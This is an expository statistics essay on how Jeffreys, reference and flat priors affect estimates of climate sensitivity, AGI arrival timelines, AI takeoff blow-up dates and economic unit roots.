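Climate scientists have had a long dispute of this kind over climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming, $S$, from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. A doubling traps roughly 4 extra watts of heat per square metre. The feedback parameter, $\alpha$, is the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. Warming stops when the two balance, so

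$$S=\frac{F}{\alpha},\qquad F\approx 4$$

Sensitivity and feedback are thus related in the same way as the mean wait for a flood and the flood rate. If we know only that $S$ lies between 1 and 10 °C, a prior flat in $S$ gives a 61% probability that $S$ exceeds 4.5 °C, while a prior flat in $\alpha$ gives 14%.

For a reference prior, $S$ and $\alpha$ are equivalent parameters of interest, because each is a one-to-one function of the other. Warming by 2100 is a different parameter of interest, since it also depends on how fast the oceans take up heat. David Frame and colleagues argued in 2005 that the purpose of a forecast should determine which prior to use. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves objected in 2011 to the popular choice of a prior flat in $S$. Over a wide range, such a prior assigns a high probability to extreme warming before any data are considered, so it poorly represents ignorance.

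Jeffreys's rule takes its answer from the kind of evidence. If the data amount to a measurement of $\alpha$ with a normal error of fixed size, the prior is flat in $\alpha$, which means that it is proportional to $1/S^2$ on the scale of sensitivity. If they amount to a measurement of $S$ with such an error, the prior is flat in $S$. For independent evidence of both kinds the information adds up, and the prior for $S$ is proportional to

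$$\sqrt{\frac{F^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2\,S^4}+\frac{1}{\sigma_S^2}}$$

where $\sigma_\alpha$ and $\sigma_S$ are the two standard errors. An analyst who instead derived a prior from one kind of evidence and then updated on the other would get a result that depends on the order, like the investigator who ran her trials in two stages.

In *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence*, Lewis and Grünwald (2017) avoided that dependence when they combined modern measurements with evidence from ancient climates. They found a median climate sensitivity of 1.87 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.1 to 4.05 °C. A frequentist method that uses no prior gave effectively identical results. This agreement is reassuring about the prior, since Jeffreys's rule is good at matching confidence limits, but it isn't evidence that the data are good, because both methods used the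 same data.

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, had already used such a prior in 2013 to rework an older study by Chris Forest and colleagues. The original 90% range for sensitivity was 2.1 to 8.9 °C. Lewis narrowed it to 2.0 to 3.6 °C, mainly by changing the statistical method, including the prior. Adding unused simulation data and revising the design of the comparison lowered the range to 1.2 to 2.2 °C. He then allowed for some uncertainties that the original had left out, which widened it to 1.0 to 3.0 °C.

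*Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a blog post about Lewis's work, argues that a Jeffreys prior is not neutral. It says that a prior is "a model of the world" and encodes information, as a model of the data does. It adds that the likelihood deserves no special trust, because it also rests on modelling assumptions.

The most influential recent estimate came from Steven Sherwood and colleagues in 2020. According to the climate website Skeptical Science, their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. A simple model reproduces both ranges almost exactly by treating all the evidence as a single measurement of $\alpha$ with normally distributed error and using a prior flat in $\alpha$. With this model we can change the prior while keeping the evidence fixed. The table shows the results for evidence as strong as theirs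 and for evidence with twice the error. All the calculations assume that sensitivity is no higher than 20 °C.

| Evidence | Prior flat in | Median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as in 2020 | Feedback | 3.1 °C | 4.8 °C |
| As strong as in 2020 | Sensitivity | 3.5 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Twice the error | Feedback | 3.1 °C | 8 °C |
| Twice the error | Sensitivity | 6 °C | 18 °C |

With the weaker evidence, the prior dominates. The figure of 18 °C mostly reflects the cut-off at 20 °C. Without a cut-off, the prior flat in sensitivity would give an improper posterior, because a normal error never completely excludes a feedback of zero. With the stronger evidence, the choice of prior moves the median by less than half a degree, but it still matters for the risk of warming above 5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues' robustness tests raised the upper ends of their two ranges to 4.5 and 5.7 °C,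 about as far as this change of prior would.

Lewis (2022) reanalysed Sherwood's assessment with a computed prior and found a median climate sensitivity of 2.16 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. The difference matters for policy because assessments like Sherwood's had led the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to raise the lower end of its likely range from 1.5 to 2.5 °C.

The change of prior can't account for a drop of that size. In the simple model, lowering the median from 3.1 to 2.16 °C by changing the prior alone would take a density that falls about as fast as $1/S^{16}$, and Jeffreys's rule gives nothing close to that steep. Lewis also corrected how Sherwood and colleagues had estimated their likelihoods, but this correction makes high sensitivities more probable. Lewis (2025), replying to critics, says that Sherwood and colleagues' method substantially underestimated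 the likelihood of high sensitivities in the historical evidence.

The remaining difference is in the input values. *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025) explains that both assessments combined the historical record with estimates of individual feedbacks and evidence from two past climates, one colder and one warmer than today's. Lewis replaced some of the inputs with values he considered more recent or better justified. Sherwood and Forest challenged his analysis in 2024, and his reply the next year was largely about how to interpret the evidence. An agreed rule for the prior wouldn't have settled that argument, because the two sides could apply it to different inputs and still get estimates about a degree apart.

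## Dating an event that has never happened: AGI timelines

Like hydrologists who have yet to record a flood, forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) must estimate the rate of an event that has not happened in the period observed. The likelihood is highest when the rate is zero. Forecasters can infer that the rate is probably not large, but not how small it is, so much of any forecast comes from the prior.

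### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and put a flat prior on that chance. For AGI, a trial can be a year of research and a success its arrival, with chance $p$. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and averaging this over the flat prior gives

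$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After $n$ failures, the probability that the next $m$ trials fail too is the ratio of two such averages:

$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $m=1$, the chance that the next trial succeeds is $1/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials, with $s=0$.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He counted each year without AGI as a failure, starting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. That made 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule gives a probability of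 $1 - 65/81$, or 20%, that AGI will arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

The Jeffreys prior for $p$, which acts like adding half a success and half a failure to the data instead of one of each, gives 11%. Davidson calls these imaginary observations virtual successes and virtual failures. The fewer the virtual successes, the faster a run of real failures lowers the estimate.

He rejects both figures because both priors are symmetric about one half, so they imply a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. Over the first ten years, the flat prior gives 91% and the Jeffreys prior 82%. Anyone in 1956 who knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have found these numbers absurd. He compares the mistake to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for another month, when most buildings last far longer. A prior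 that starts too optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures, because only those failures have lowered its estimate.

Davidson wanted a probability that people could plan around. For that purpose, a prior's ridiculous forecast for 1957 is good evidence against its forecast for 2036, even though Bernardo could reply that a formal prior was never meant to represent anyone's belief about 1956.

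He also objects that the choice of a year as the length of a trial is arbitrary. With the flat prior, the probability of AGI in the first decade is 91% if a trial lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month. The other columns of this table show the same calculation for the Jeffreys prior and for the forecast to 2036.

| Length of a trial | First decade, flat | First decade, Jeffreys | 2021–2036, flat | 2021–2036, Jeffreys |
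|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 75% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| One year | 91% | 82% | 19.8% | 10.5% |
| One month | 99% | 95% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

A prior that is flat in the yearly chance is not flat in the monthly chance, which explains the flat columns. Jeffreys's rule would handle that conversion correctly, but switching from yearly to monthly records also changes the experiment. A yearly record shows only whether at least one arrival occurred during the year, so it can hardly distinguish a rate of five arrivals a year from a rate of fifty. Because a monthly record can distinguish them, the rule gives high rates more weight when the records are monthly.

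After 64 years without AGI, the length of a trial barely affects the forecast, because the record has ruled out the high rates on which the priors disagree. The complaint about trial length is fair for a forecast made in 1956, but not for the 20% estimate. The reason to distrust that estimate is that the same method gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year.

### Removing the trials

When a record is short, the choice of trial length can affect the forecast substantially. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gives 48%.

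Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a constant rate $\lambda$ in continuous time. Like Jaynes, they argue that the prior should have the same form in any unit of time, which leads them to $1/\lambda$. After $S$ events in $T$ years, the posterior is proportional to $\lambda^{S-1}e^{-T\lambda}$, and the probability of no event in the next $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{S}$$

Using the record of large earthquakes in Chile since 2010, this method gave a 62% chance of another before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. Using the record since 1906, which contains fourteen such earthquakes, the figures were 56% and 60%. The choice of rule matters less as events accumulate.

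With no events, the posterior is proportional to $\lambda^{-1}e^{-T\lambda}$, which is improper because it has infinite mass near zero. Putting $S=0$ into the formula anyway gives a 100% probability that the event won't happen, which Sevilla and Erdil rightly call absurd. They add one virtual success, so that the probability of no event becomes $T/(T+t)$. Laplace's rule approaches the same formula as the trials get shorter. So does a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives shorter computer programs more prior weight. Sevilla and Erdil also point out that adding the virtual success is equivalent to assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment during the wait, like the traveller at the bus stop.

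This removes the dependence on the length of a trial. But adding the imaginary event turns $1/\lambda$ into a flat prior on the rate, and that prior's dependence on scale caused the trouble with floods. The argument about units also doesn't support one virtual success over half of one, since a prior proportional to any power of $\lambda$ gives forecasts that don't depend on the unit of time.

Davidson's objection applies more strongly to the new formula. After one day of AI research without AGI, the formula would have given a 99.7% chance of AGI within the following year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. They consider it a useful rule of thumb for quick estimates, but no substitute for careful analysis.

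### Seventy years without an event

Suppose that an event has not happened in 70 years, roughly the age of AI research, and we want the probability that it happens in the next ten. We assume a constant yearly rate $\lambda$. With a prior proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of virtual successes, the answer is

$$1-\left(\frac{70}{80}\right)^{k}$$

A flat prior on the rate has $k=1$ and gives 12.5%. The Jeffreys prior for a count over a fixed period is $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which has $k=\tfrac12$ and gives 6.5%. The median remaining wait is 70 years under the flat prior and 210 years under the Jeffreys prior.

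But people watching for AGI aren't counting arrivals over a fixed period. They are waiting for the first one, and the question is settled when it comes. Suppose their plan was to watch until the event or until year 70, whichever came first. The chance of seeing the event under this plan is $1-e^{-70\lambda}$, and the Fisher information is that chance divided by $\lambda^2$, so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to

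$$\frac{\sqrt{1-e^{-70\lambda}}}{\lambda}$$

For small rates this behaves like $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which keeps the posterior proper. For large rates it behaves like $1/\lambda$, so compared with the prior for a fixed period it puts less weight on them. The forecast is

$$1-\frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{-1}\sqrt{1-e^{-70\lambda}}\;e^{-80\lambda}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{-1}\sqrt{1-e^{-70\lambda}}\;e^{-70\lambda}\,d\lambda}$$

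and numerical integration gives about 5.5%.

The stopping rule affects the prior here, as it did in the investigator's trials. If the watchers had planned to wait up to 1,000 years, the same 70 years without AGI would give 3.3%. If they had planned to wait until AGI arrived, the prior would be $1/\lambda$ and there would be no proper posterior.

| Plan or prior | Chance in the next 10 years |
|---|---|
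| Flat prior on the rate | 12.5% |
| Jeffreys, count over 70 years | 6.5% |
| Jeffreys, until the event or year 70 | 5.5% |
| Jeffreys, until the event or year 1,000 | 3.3% |
| Jeffreys, until the event | none |

Nobody at Dartmouth chose between these plans, so a forecaster can't look up which Jeffreys prior is the right one.

Ruling out very low rates rescues the prior $1/\lambda$, but the cut-off then determines the forecast. Excluding rates below one per thousand years gives a probability of 5.8%, compared with 1.5% for a cut-off of one per million years and 0.8% for one per billion years. Seventy years without AGI is too short a record to distinguish between these cut-offs.

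### Years or doublings

All of these calculations assume that each year carries the same chance of AGI. Someone who thinks computing power drives AI progress might prefer to assume the same chance for each doubling of compute, the amount of computation developers use to build their largest AI systems. The forecaster therefore has to choose a clock, the quantity used to measure opportunities for AGI to occur.

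For illustration, suppose that compute has doubled 30 times so far and will double 20 more times in the next decade. With a constant rate per doubling and the Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of doublings, the probability of the event in that decade is

$$1-\left(\frac{30}{50}\right)^{1/2} = 22.5\%$$

The same prior with a yearly clock gave 6.5%.

An invariant rule doesn't reconcile the two, because a constant rate per doubling and a constant yearly rate $\lambda$ are different sampling models, and relabelling $\lambda$ can't turn one into the other. On these figures, compute doubled about 0.43 times a year in the past and will double twice a year in the next decade. A constant rate per doubling therefore means that the yearly rate rises almost fivefold, while the yearly model keeps it the same.

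The record also doesn't help us choose between measuring time in years and measuring it in doublings. For every yearly rate, some rate per doubling makes 70 years without AGI exactly as probable.

With these priors, the forecast depends only on what fraction of the total exposure, past and future, lies in the past. Any measure of exposure that grows at a constant rate over calendar time gives the same forecast as counting years, whatever its units, while one that grows at an increasing rate gives a higher forecast. Twenty doublings multiply compute by about a million, so if each operation, rather than each doubling, had the same chance of producing AGI, the forecast for the decade would be 99.9%. Davidson found a smaller increase when he applied Laplace's rule with one year of one researcher's work as the trial, which raised his probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%.

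Davidson prefers to count percentage increases in effort rather than absolute amounts. He explains that counting absolute amounts puts almost all the probability of AGI within one or two orders of magnitude of effort and, if effort grows exponentially, within about twenty years. He considers that far too precise for someone who is deeply uncertain how hard AGI is.

He also derives the percentage clock from a standard economic model of research. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, $L$ the number of researchers and $R$ the total researcher-years so far. The model is

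$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A^{\phi},\qquad \phi<1$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and $\phi$ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. Dividing by $A^\phi$ and integrating shows that $A$ is proportional to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$. One per cent more research therefore always improves the technology by the same percentage. If every such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, then so does every one per cent of research.

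That last assumption matters most. Davidson defends it by arguing that successive percentage steps seem to involve similar amounts of real progress. This is a reasonable impression of how technology develops, but it is a claim about the world, and someone who knew nothing about AI research would have no basis for it.

### Reference classes in place of ignorance

Davidson concluded from all this that he shouldn't trust priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry. He kept the machinery of Laplace's rule but replaced the 50% chance on the first trial with a chance of $1/N$, chosen by looking at comparable projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. With one virtual success there are $N-1$ virtual failures, and the probability of AGI in the next $m$ years after $n$ failed ones is

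$$\frac{m}{N-1+n+m}$$

His central choice was $N=300$, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research. It gives a $16/(299+64+16)$, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by 2036, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave. The prior contributes 299 imaginary failures, almost five for each of the 64 real ones. He sets $N$ by asking how likely success is within some number of years, so switching from yearly to monthly trials no longer matters. There are more trials, but each has a smaller chance of success.

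He drew on four reference classes, which are groups of past or current projects that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 |
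| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He considered the ambitious technologies the most informative class and listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, which he tried to allow for in the lower estimate of 1/300. The data on mathematical conjectures were the best he had, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He described all four arguments as fairly weak.

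The choice of clock still mattered. His central estimates for 2036 were as follows.

| Clock | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 8% |
| Compute | 15% |

The number of AI researchers seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%. Davidson took 4.3% as the normal pace for the fields behind his estimate of 1/300, so he counted each year of AI research as about two and a half trials. That gives about 159 failed trials by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036, so the probability is $40/(299+159+40)$, or 8%. Under Laplace's rule, multiplying past and future trials by the same factor would have made almost no difference. It matters here because the 299 virtual failures stay fixed.

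The compute figure is more speculative. It relies partly on converting research into an equivalent amount of compute. Over seven years, the compute needed by image-recognition algorithms fell by a factor of 44 while total research roughly doubled, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. Other parts of the estimate compare AI with the computation in a human brain over a lifetime or in the whole of animal evolution. He averaged four such models, assuming that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. In two of the four, he started counting only when developers had roughly enough compute to run a human brain for two weeks, which excluded most of the failures before 2020.

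Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's report, says that the framework depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, which rests on a subjective selection of reference classes. Increasing that probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the range Davidson favoured, raises the calendar-year forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%. Once a forecaster has settled on a reference class, the choice between formal priors matters much less. With the first-trial probability fixed at 1/300, replacing one virtual success with the Jeffreys prior's half lowers the forecast only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

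Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Forecasters who gave those ambitions much weight would get far lower probabilities of AGI. Davidson replies that serious research fields weren't pursuing them, and that human beings show that general intelligence is possible. Sevilla and Erdil consider his method a solid choice when there is good background information, but they find the number of virtual successes less well motivated and want it treated more rigorously.

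Another objection is that the model makes AGI most likely to arrive in the first year, even though it was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, because so much had to come first. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must solve several independent problems to get AGI, keeping the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred. These modest changes depend on his assumption that nobody knows how many of the problems are already solved. If three independent problems were each still unsolved after 64 years of effort, even Laplace's rule, which starts with a generous 50% chance of success in the first year, would give less than a 1% chance of solving all three by 2036.

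For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each clock 30% of the initial weight and the hypothesis that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. He then updated the weights to account for the failures up to 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

### What forecasters use now

Davidson's figures are now mainly of historical interest. He offered them as a starting point for someone who had been isolated since 1956, hearing only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately left out what AI systems could do. In his framework, more years without AGI can only lower the estimate, unless the forecast growth of research and compute changes. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his 8% would fall to 4.6%.

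Forecasters who watched the systems themselves moved the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasting methods in use. Language models drafted the report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and people checked and revised it. The quantitative methods it covers are expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on compute, and the extrapolation of measured trends, and they do not include formal priors for ignorance.

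On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 compute model had a median of about 2050, and versions with newer trend data have central estimates around 2030.

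These methods also have weaknesses. Experts have no track record at predicting AGI, and in a limited set of past predictions they tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were predicting. Sarma and colleagues also warn that Metaculus needs a precise test for whether AGI has arrived, which is usually easier to pass than the broader idea. A change of wording in the 2023 survey, from machines that can do every task to the full automation of labour, moved the median from 2047 to 2116. That is a larger gap than any of the priors in this section's 70-year example would produce by themselves in a ten-year forecast, though the two are hard to compare directly.

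The problem of scale also arises in compute models. One of the four that Davidson averaged assumes that AGI will need between $10^{21}$ operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks, and $10^{41}$, his figure for evolution. It keeps 20% of the probability for amounts above that range and spreads the rest evenly over the logarithm of the number of operations. With the higher spending path, it gives a 29% chance of AGI by 2036, when the largest training run would use almost $10^{30}$ operations. Spreading the same probability evenly over the number of operations itself would make the chance less than one in a hundred billion. Nobody proposes that, because a forecaster who is unsure how many zeros the answer has will think in logarithms. But choosing a logarithmic scale is a judgement about AI that the forecaster has to make before any rule can supply a prior.

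## Growth parameters and blow-up dates in takeoff models

A takeoff model describes how fast AI capability grows once AI systems do part of the research that improves them. Its main unknown is how much progress speeds up further progress. A small change in that parameter can move the predicted date of runaway growth by years, so a prior that looks mild for the parameter can imply an extreme prior for the date.

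### An equation with a blow-up date

Let $x$ be the quality of AI software, in units that make $x=1$ at the start, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=g\,x^{1+\varepsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the initial growth rate and $\varepsilon$ measures the feedback. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, growth is exponential. If it is negative, growth slows down. If it is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Dividing by $x^{1+\varepsilon}$ and integrating gives $x^{-\varepsilon}=1-\varepsilon g t$, so

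$$\ln x(t)=-\frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon g t)}{\varepsilon},\qquad T^*=\frac{1}{\varepsilon g}$$

where $T^*$ is the blow-up date, at which $x$ becomes infinite.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take their values from an economic model of research. In that model, the pace of improvement rises with research effort to the power 1.40, and a second exponent, 1.01, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, effort is proportional to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the exponents, 0.39. They set $g$ to $\ln 2/4.5$, or 0.154 per month, the rate at which steady growth would double $x$ every 4.5 months. With these values, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months. Because growth accelerates from the start, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. If it took 4.5 months, the blow-up would come after 19.00 months.

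Li and colleagues present these dates as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody expects software quality to become infinite, so $T^*$ is best read as the point where the equation stops being usable. They also cite an earlier blow-up date, 13 November 2026, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues got in 1960 by fitting the case $\varepsilon=1$ to two thousand years of world population. That date has now passed without the population becoming infinite.

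### The Jeffreys prior for the growth parameter

Suppose a forecaster knows $g$ and plans to measure $\ln x$ once, $t$ months after the start, with a normal error of fixed size. The Fisher information about $\varepsilon$ is then the square of the derivative of $\ln x(t)$ with respect to $\varepsilon$, divided by the error variance. Its square root gives the Jeffreys prior:

$$p(\varepsilon)\;\propto\;\frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon g t)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{gt}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon g t)}$$

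This prior is flat in the logarithm of capability on the measurement date, so the mass between two values of $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the corresponding predicted values of $\ln x(t)$.

If the forecaster measures at month 6, the density at $\varepsilon=0.39$ is about 1.8 times the density near zero, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ it is 2.2 times. If she waits until month 12, these ratios rise to 5 and 22.5. At month 12, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 increases predicted capability only from 6.3 to 7.7 times its starting level, a difference that a noisy measurement could easily miss. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases it from 29 to 174 times its starting level. The second interval therefore gets about nine times as much mass as the first.

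The density becomes infinite at $\varepsilon=1/(gt)$, where the blow-up falls on the measurement date. At month 12, this value is $\varepsilon=0.541$. The mass just below it is also infinite, because predicted capability grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches it. All negative values of $\varepsilon$ together have only as much mass as the values from 0 to 0.43.

The rule gives more weight to values of $\varepsilon$ that a month-12 measurement could distinguish from nearby values, and the equation makes nearby values easy to distinguish when the blow-up is close. This extra weight is not a reason to expect a blow-up soon after month 12. Someone with the same knowledge of AI who planned to measure at month 6 would get a much flatter prior.

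Using the blow-up date as the parameter doesn't help. Applied directly to $T^*$, the rule gives

$$p(T^*)\;\propto\;\ln\!\left(1-\frac{t}{T^*}\right)+\frac{t}{T^*-t}$$

which is exactly what the prior for $\varepsilon$ becomes after conversion. Flat priors on $\varepsilon$ and $T^*$ do disagree, as they did for flood rates and waiting times. The table compares several priors when the forecaster limits $\varepsilon$ to between 0.1 and 0.5, which puts the blow-up between months 13 and 65.

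| Prior | Probability of a blow-up within 24 months |
|---|---|
| Flat in the blow-up date | 21% |
| Flat in $\varepsilon$ | 57% |
| Jeffreys, one measurement at month 6 | 65% |
| Jeffreys, one measurement at month 12 | 83% |

A different kind of record can remove the prior's slope. Li and colleagues study a random version of the equation in which improvements arrive one at a time, each multiplying $x$ by $1+h$, at a rate proportional to $x^\varepsilon$. Suppose the forecaster knows the initial rate and records the waits for the first $n$ improvements. After $k$ improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by $k\varepsilon\ln(1+h)$. Each wait gives the same amount of information about the logarithm of its own rate, so the total information about $\varepsilon$ is the same for every $\varepsilon$. The Jeffreys prior is therefore flat in $\varepsilon$, and the probability in the table returns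 to 57%. The prior depends on whether the record ends at a fixed date or after a fixed number of events, as it did for the investigator who could stop after twelve trials or after three successes.

The rule has advantages once there are data. Suppose measured capability at month 12 is 26 times its starting level, with a standard error of a factor of two. Under a prior flat in $T^*$ with no upper limit, the posterior is improper, as it was for climate sensitivity, because the measurement can't exclude exponential growth. The Jeffreys prior gives a proper posterior with a median of $\varepsilon=0.39$, and its upper and lower limits cover the true value almost exactly as often as stated. But the choice of prior still matters. If $\varepsilon$ must be positive, the probability of a blow-up within 24 months is 86% under the Jeffreys prior and 68% under the flat prior on $\varepsilon$.

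I would not use the 83% from the table for planning. It comes mostly from values of $\varepsilon$ for which the equation is about to fail. Li and colleagues prove that capability stays finite at every date if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, however short. Any bounded range of $\varepsilon$ would then have finite mass under the rule. A delay of a few days would barely change the first months of data, but it would remove the infinite mass at 0.541.

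### The dispute over explosive trends in economics

Econometricians argued over a similar prior in 1991. Their model was the autoregression

$$y_t=\rho\,y_{t-1}+e_t$$

in which each value of an economic series is $\rho$ times the previous value plus a random shock. If $\rho$ is below 1, the effect of a shock fades. If $\rho$ equals 1, the series is a random walk and shocks last for ever, a case that econometricians call a unit root. If $\rho$ is above 1, the series explodes. The practical question was whether recessions do lasting damage or whether output returns to its old trend.

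Several Bayesians had put a flat prior on $\rho$ and concluded that most American economic series return to a trend. Phillips (1991), in *To Criticize the Critics*, replied that the flat prior had produced much of this result, because it ignores how strongly $\rho$ affects what a series looks like. He used Jeffreys's rule instead. With $n$ observations, a starting value of zero and no trend in the model, it gives

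$$p(\rho)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\left(n-\frac{1-\rho^{2n}}{1-\rho^2}\right)}$$

An explosive series spreads out widely, which makes $\rho$ easy to measure, so the prior density rises steeply above $\rho=1$. With 50 observations, the density at $\rho=1.1$ is 16 times the density at 1, and with 100 observations it is more than 900 times. This model has no blow-up date, so the prior mass is finite over any bounded range of $\rho$, but the prior still puts more weight on explosive growth when the series is longer.

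The choice of prior affected the economic conclusions. In a standard set of fourteen series, Phillips found evidence of lasting shocks in seven with his prior, while with flat priors all but three appeared to return to a trend. His simulations supported the complaint about flat priors. When he generated random walks of 50 observations and fitted a model with an intercept and a trend, the average posterior probability that $\rho \geq 1$ was only 4.6% with the flat prior, compared with 30% with the Jeffreys prior.

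Schotman and Van Dijk (1991), in *On Bayesian Routes to Unit Roots*, pointed out that 30% is still low for series that are random walks. In the simpler model without intercept or trend, the Jeffreys prior gave 62.5%, which is too high. They traced part of the difference to the trend. If the model describes the series as fluctuations around a trend line, the level of that line has no meaning when $\rho=1$, and the Jeffreys density falls to zero there. Adding a trend therefore removes prior weight from the hypothesis being tested, although the economist has learned nothing new about $\rho$. They also objected that much of the evidence against a return to trend came from highly explosive values of $\rho$, which, like values below 1, are not unit roots.

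Flat priors had worse problems in some cases. Schotman and Van Dijk showed that a flat prior on the parameters of the trend-line version puts all the posterior probability on a unit root, whatever the data. The Jeffreys prior cancels the term that causes this. Stock (1991), in *Bayesian Approaches to the 'Unit Root' Problem*, reported that nominal 95% intervals from the flat prior contained the true value in only 39% of simulated random walks with a fitted trend. But he cited other simulations, with a true $\rho$ of 0.5, in which the Jeffreys prior pulled estimates substantially towards 1 and the flat prior did not. Stock concluded that economists who want results close to classical confidence intervals should calculate those intervals instead of using a prior.

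Leamer (1991), in *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics'*, thought it unwise to form a prior about $\rho$ before knowing the variable and the unit of time. He expected $\rho$ to be just below 1 for the quarterly American savings rate, but about 1.03 for yearly inflation-adjusted stock prices, because investors earn a positive return. He was also unimpressed by invariance, because he thought an economist who uses $\rho$ and one who uses $\rho^3$ could reconcile their priors by talking to each other.

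Leamer also suspected that if $\rho$ had to lie between 0 and 1.5, Phillips's prior would give a tiny probability to values below 1. The formula above confirms this, giving those values a probability of less than one in a million with 50 observations and about three in a quadrillion with 100. Few economists would accept that either figure describes ignorance about a savings rate.

Reference priors did not settle the matter. Berger and Yang (1994), in *Noninformative Priors and Bayesian Testing for the AR(1) Model*, found that the reference prior seems to work well when $\rho$ is between $-1$ and 1 but runs into difficulties in the explosive range. They recommended a proper prior built by symmetry, which Yang and Berger, in *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors*, list as

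$$p(\rho)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} & |\rho|<1\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2\pi|\rho|\sqrt{\rho^2-1}} & |\rho|>1\end{cases}$$

Replacing $\rho$ with $1/\rho$ in the first line gives the second. The prior therefore gives explosive series, including those that alternate in sign, a probability of 50%, however long the record is. This is a sensible repair, but the 50% comes from the decision to treat $\rho$ and $1/\rho$ alike. A takeoff forecaster could make a similar decision about positive and negative $\varepsilon$, but would have to defend it as an opinion about AI research.

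### How takeoff models set their inputs

Growth is explosive when $r$, the ratio of the two research exponents, is above 1. Li and colleagues' central values give an $r$ of 1.386. To represent uncertainty about $r$, they choose a log-normal distribution that matches a 90% credible interval published by others, 0.727 to 2.094. With $g$ fixed, this gives a 74% probability of explosive growth. If growth is explosive, the median blow-up time is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

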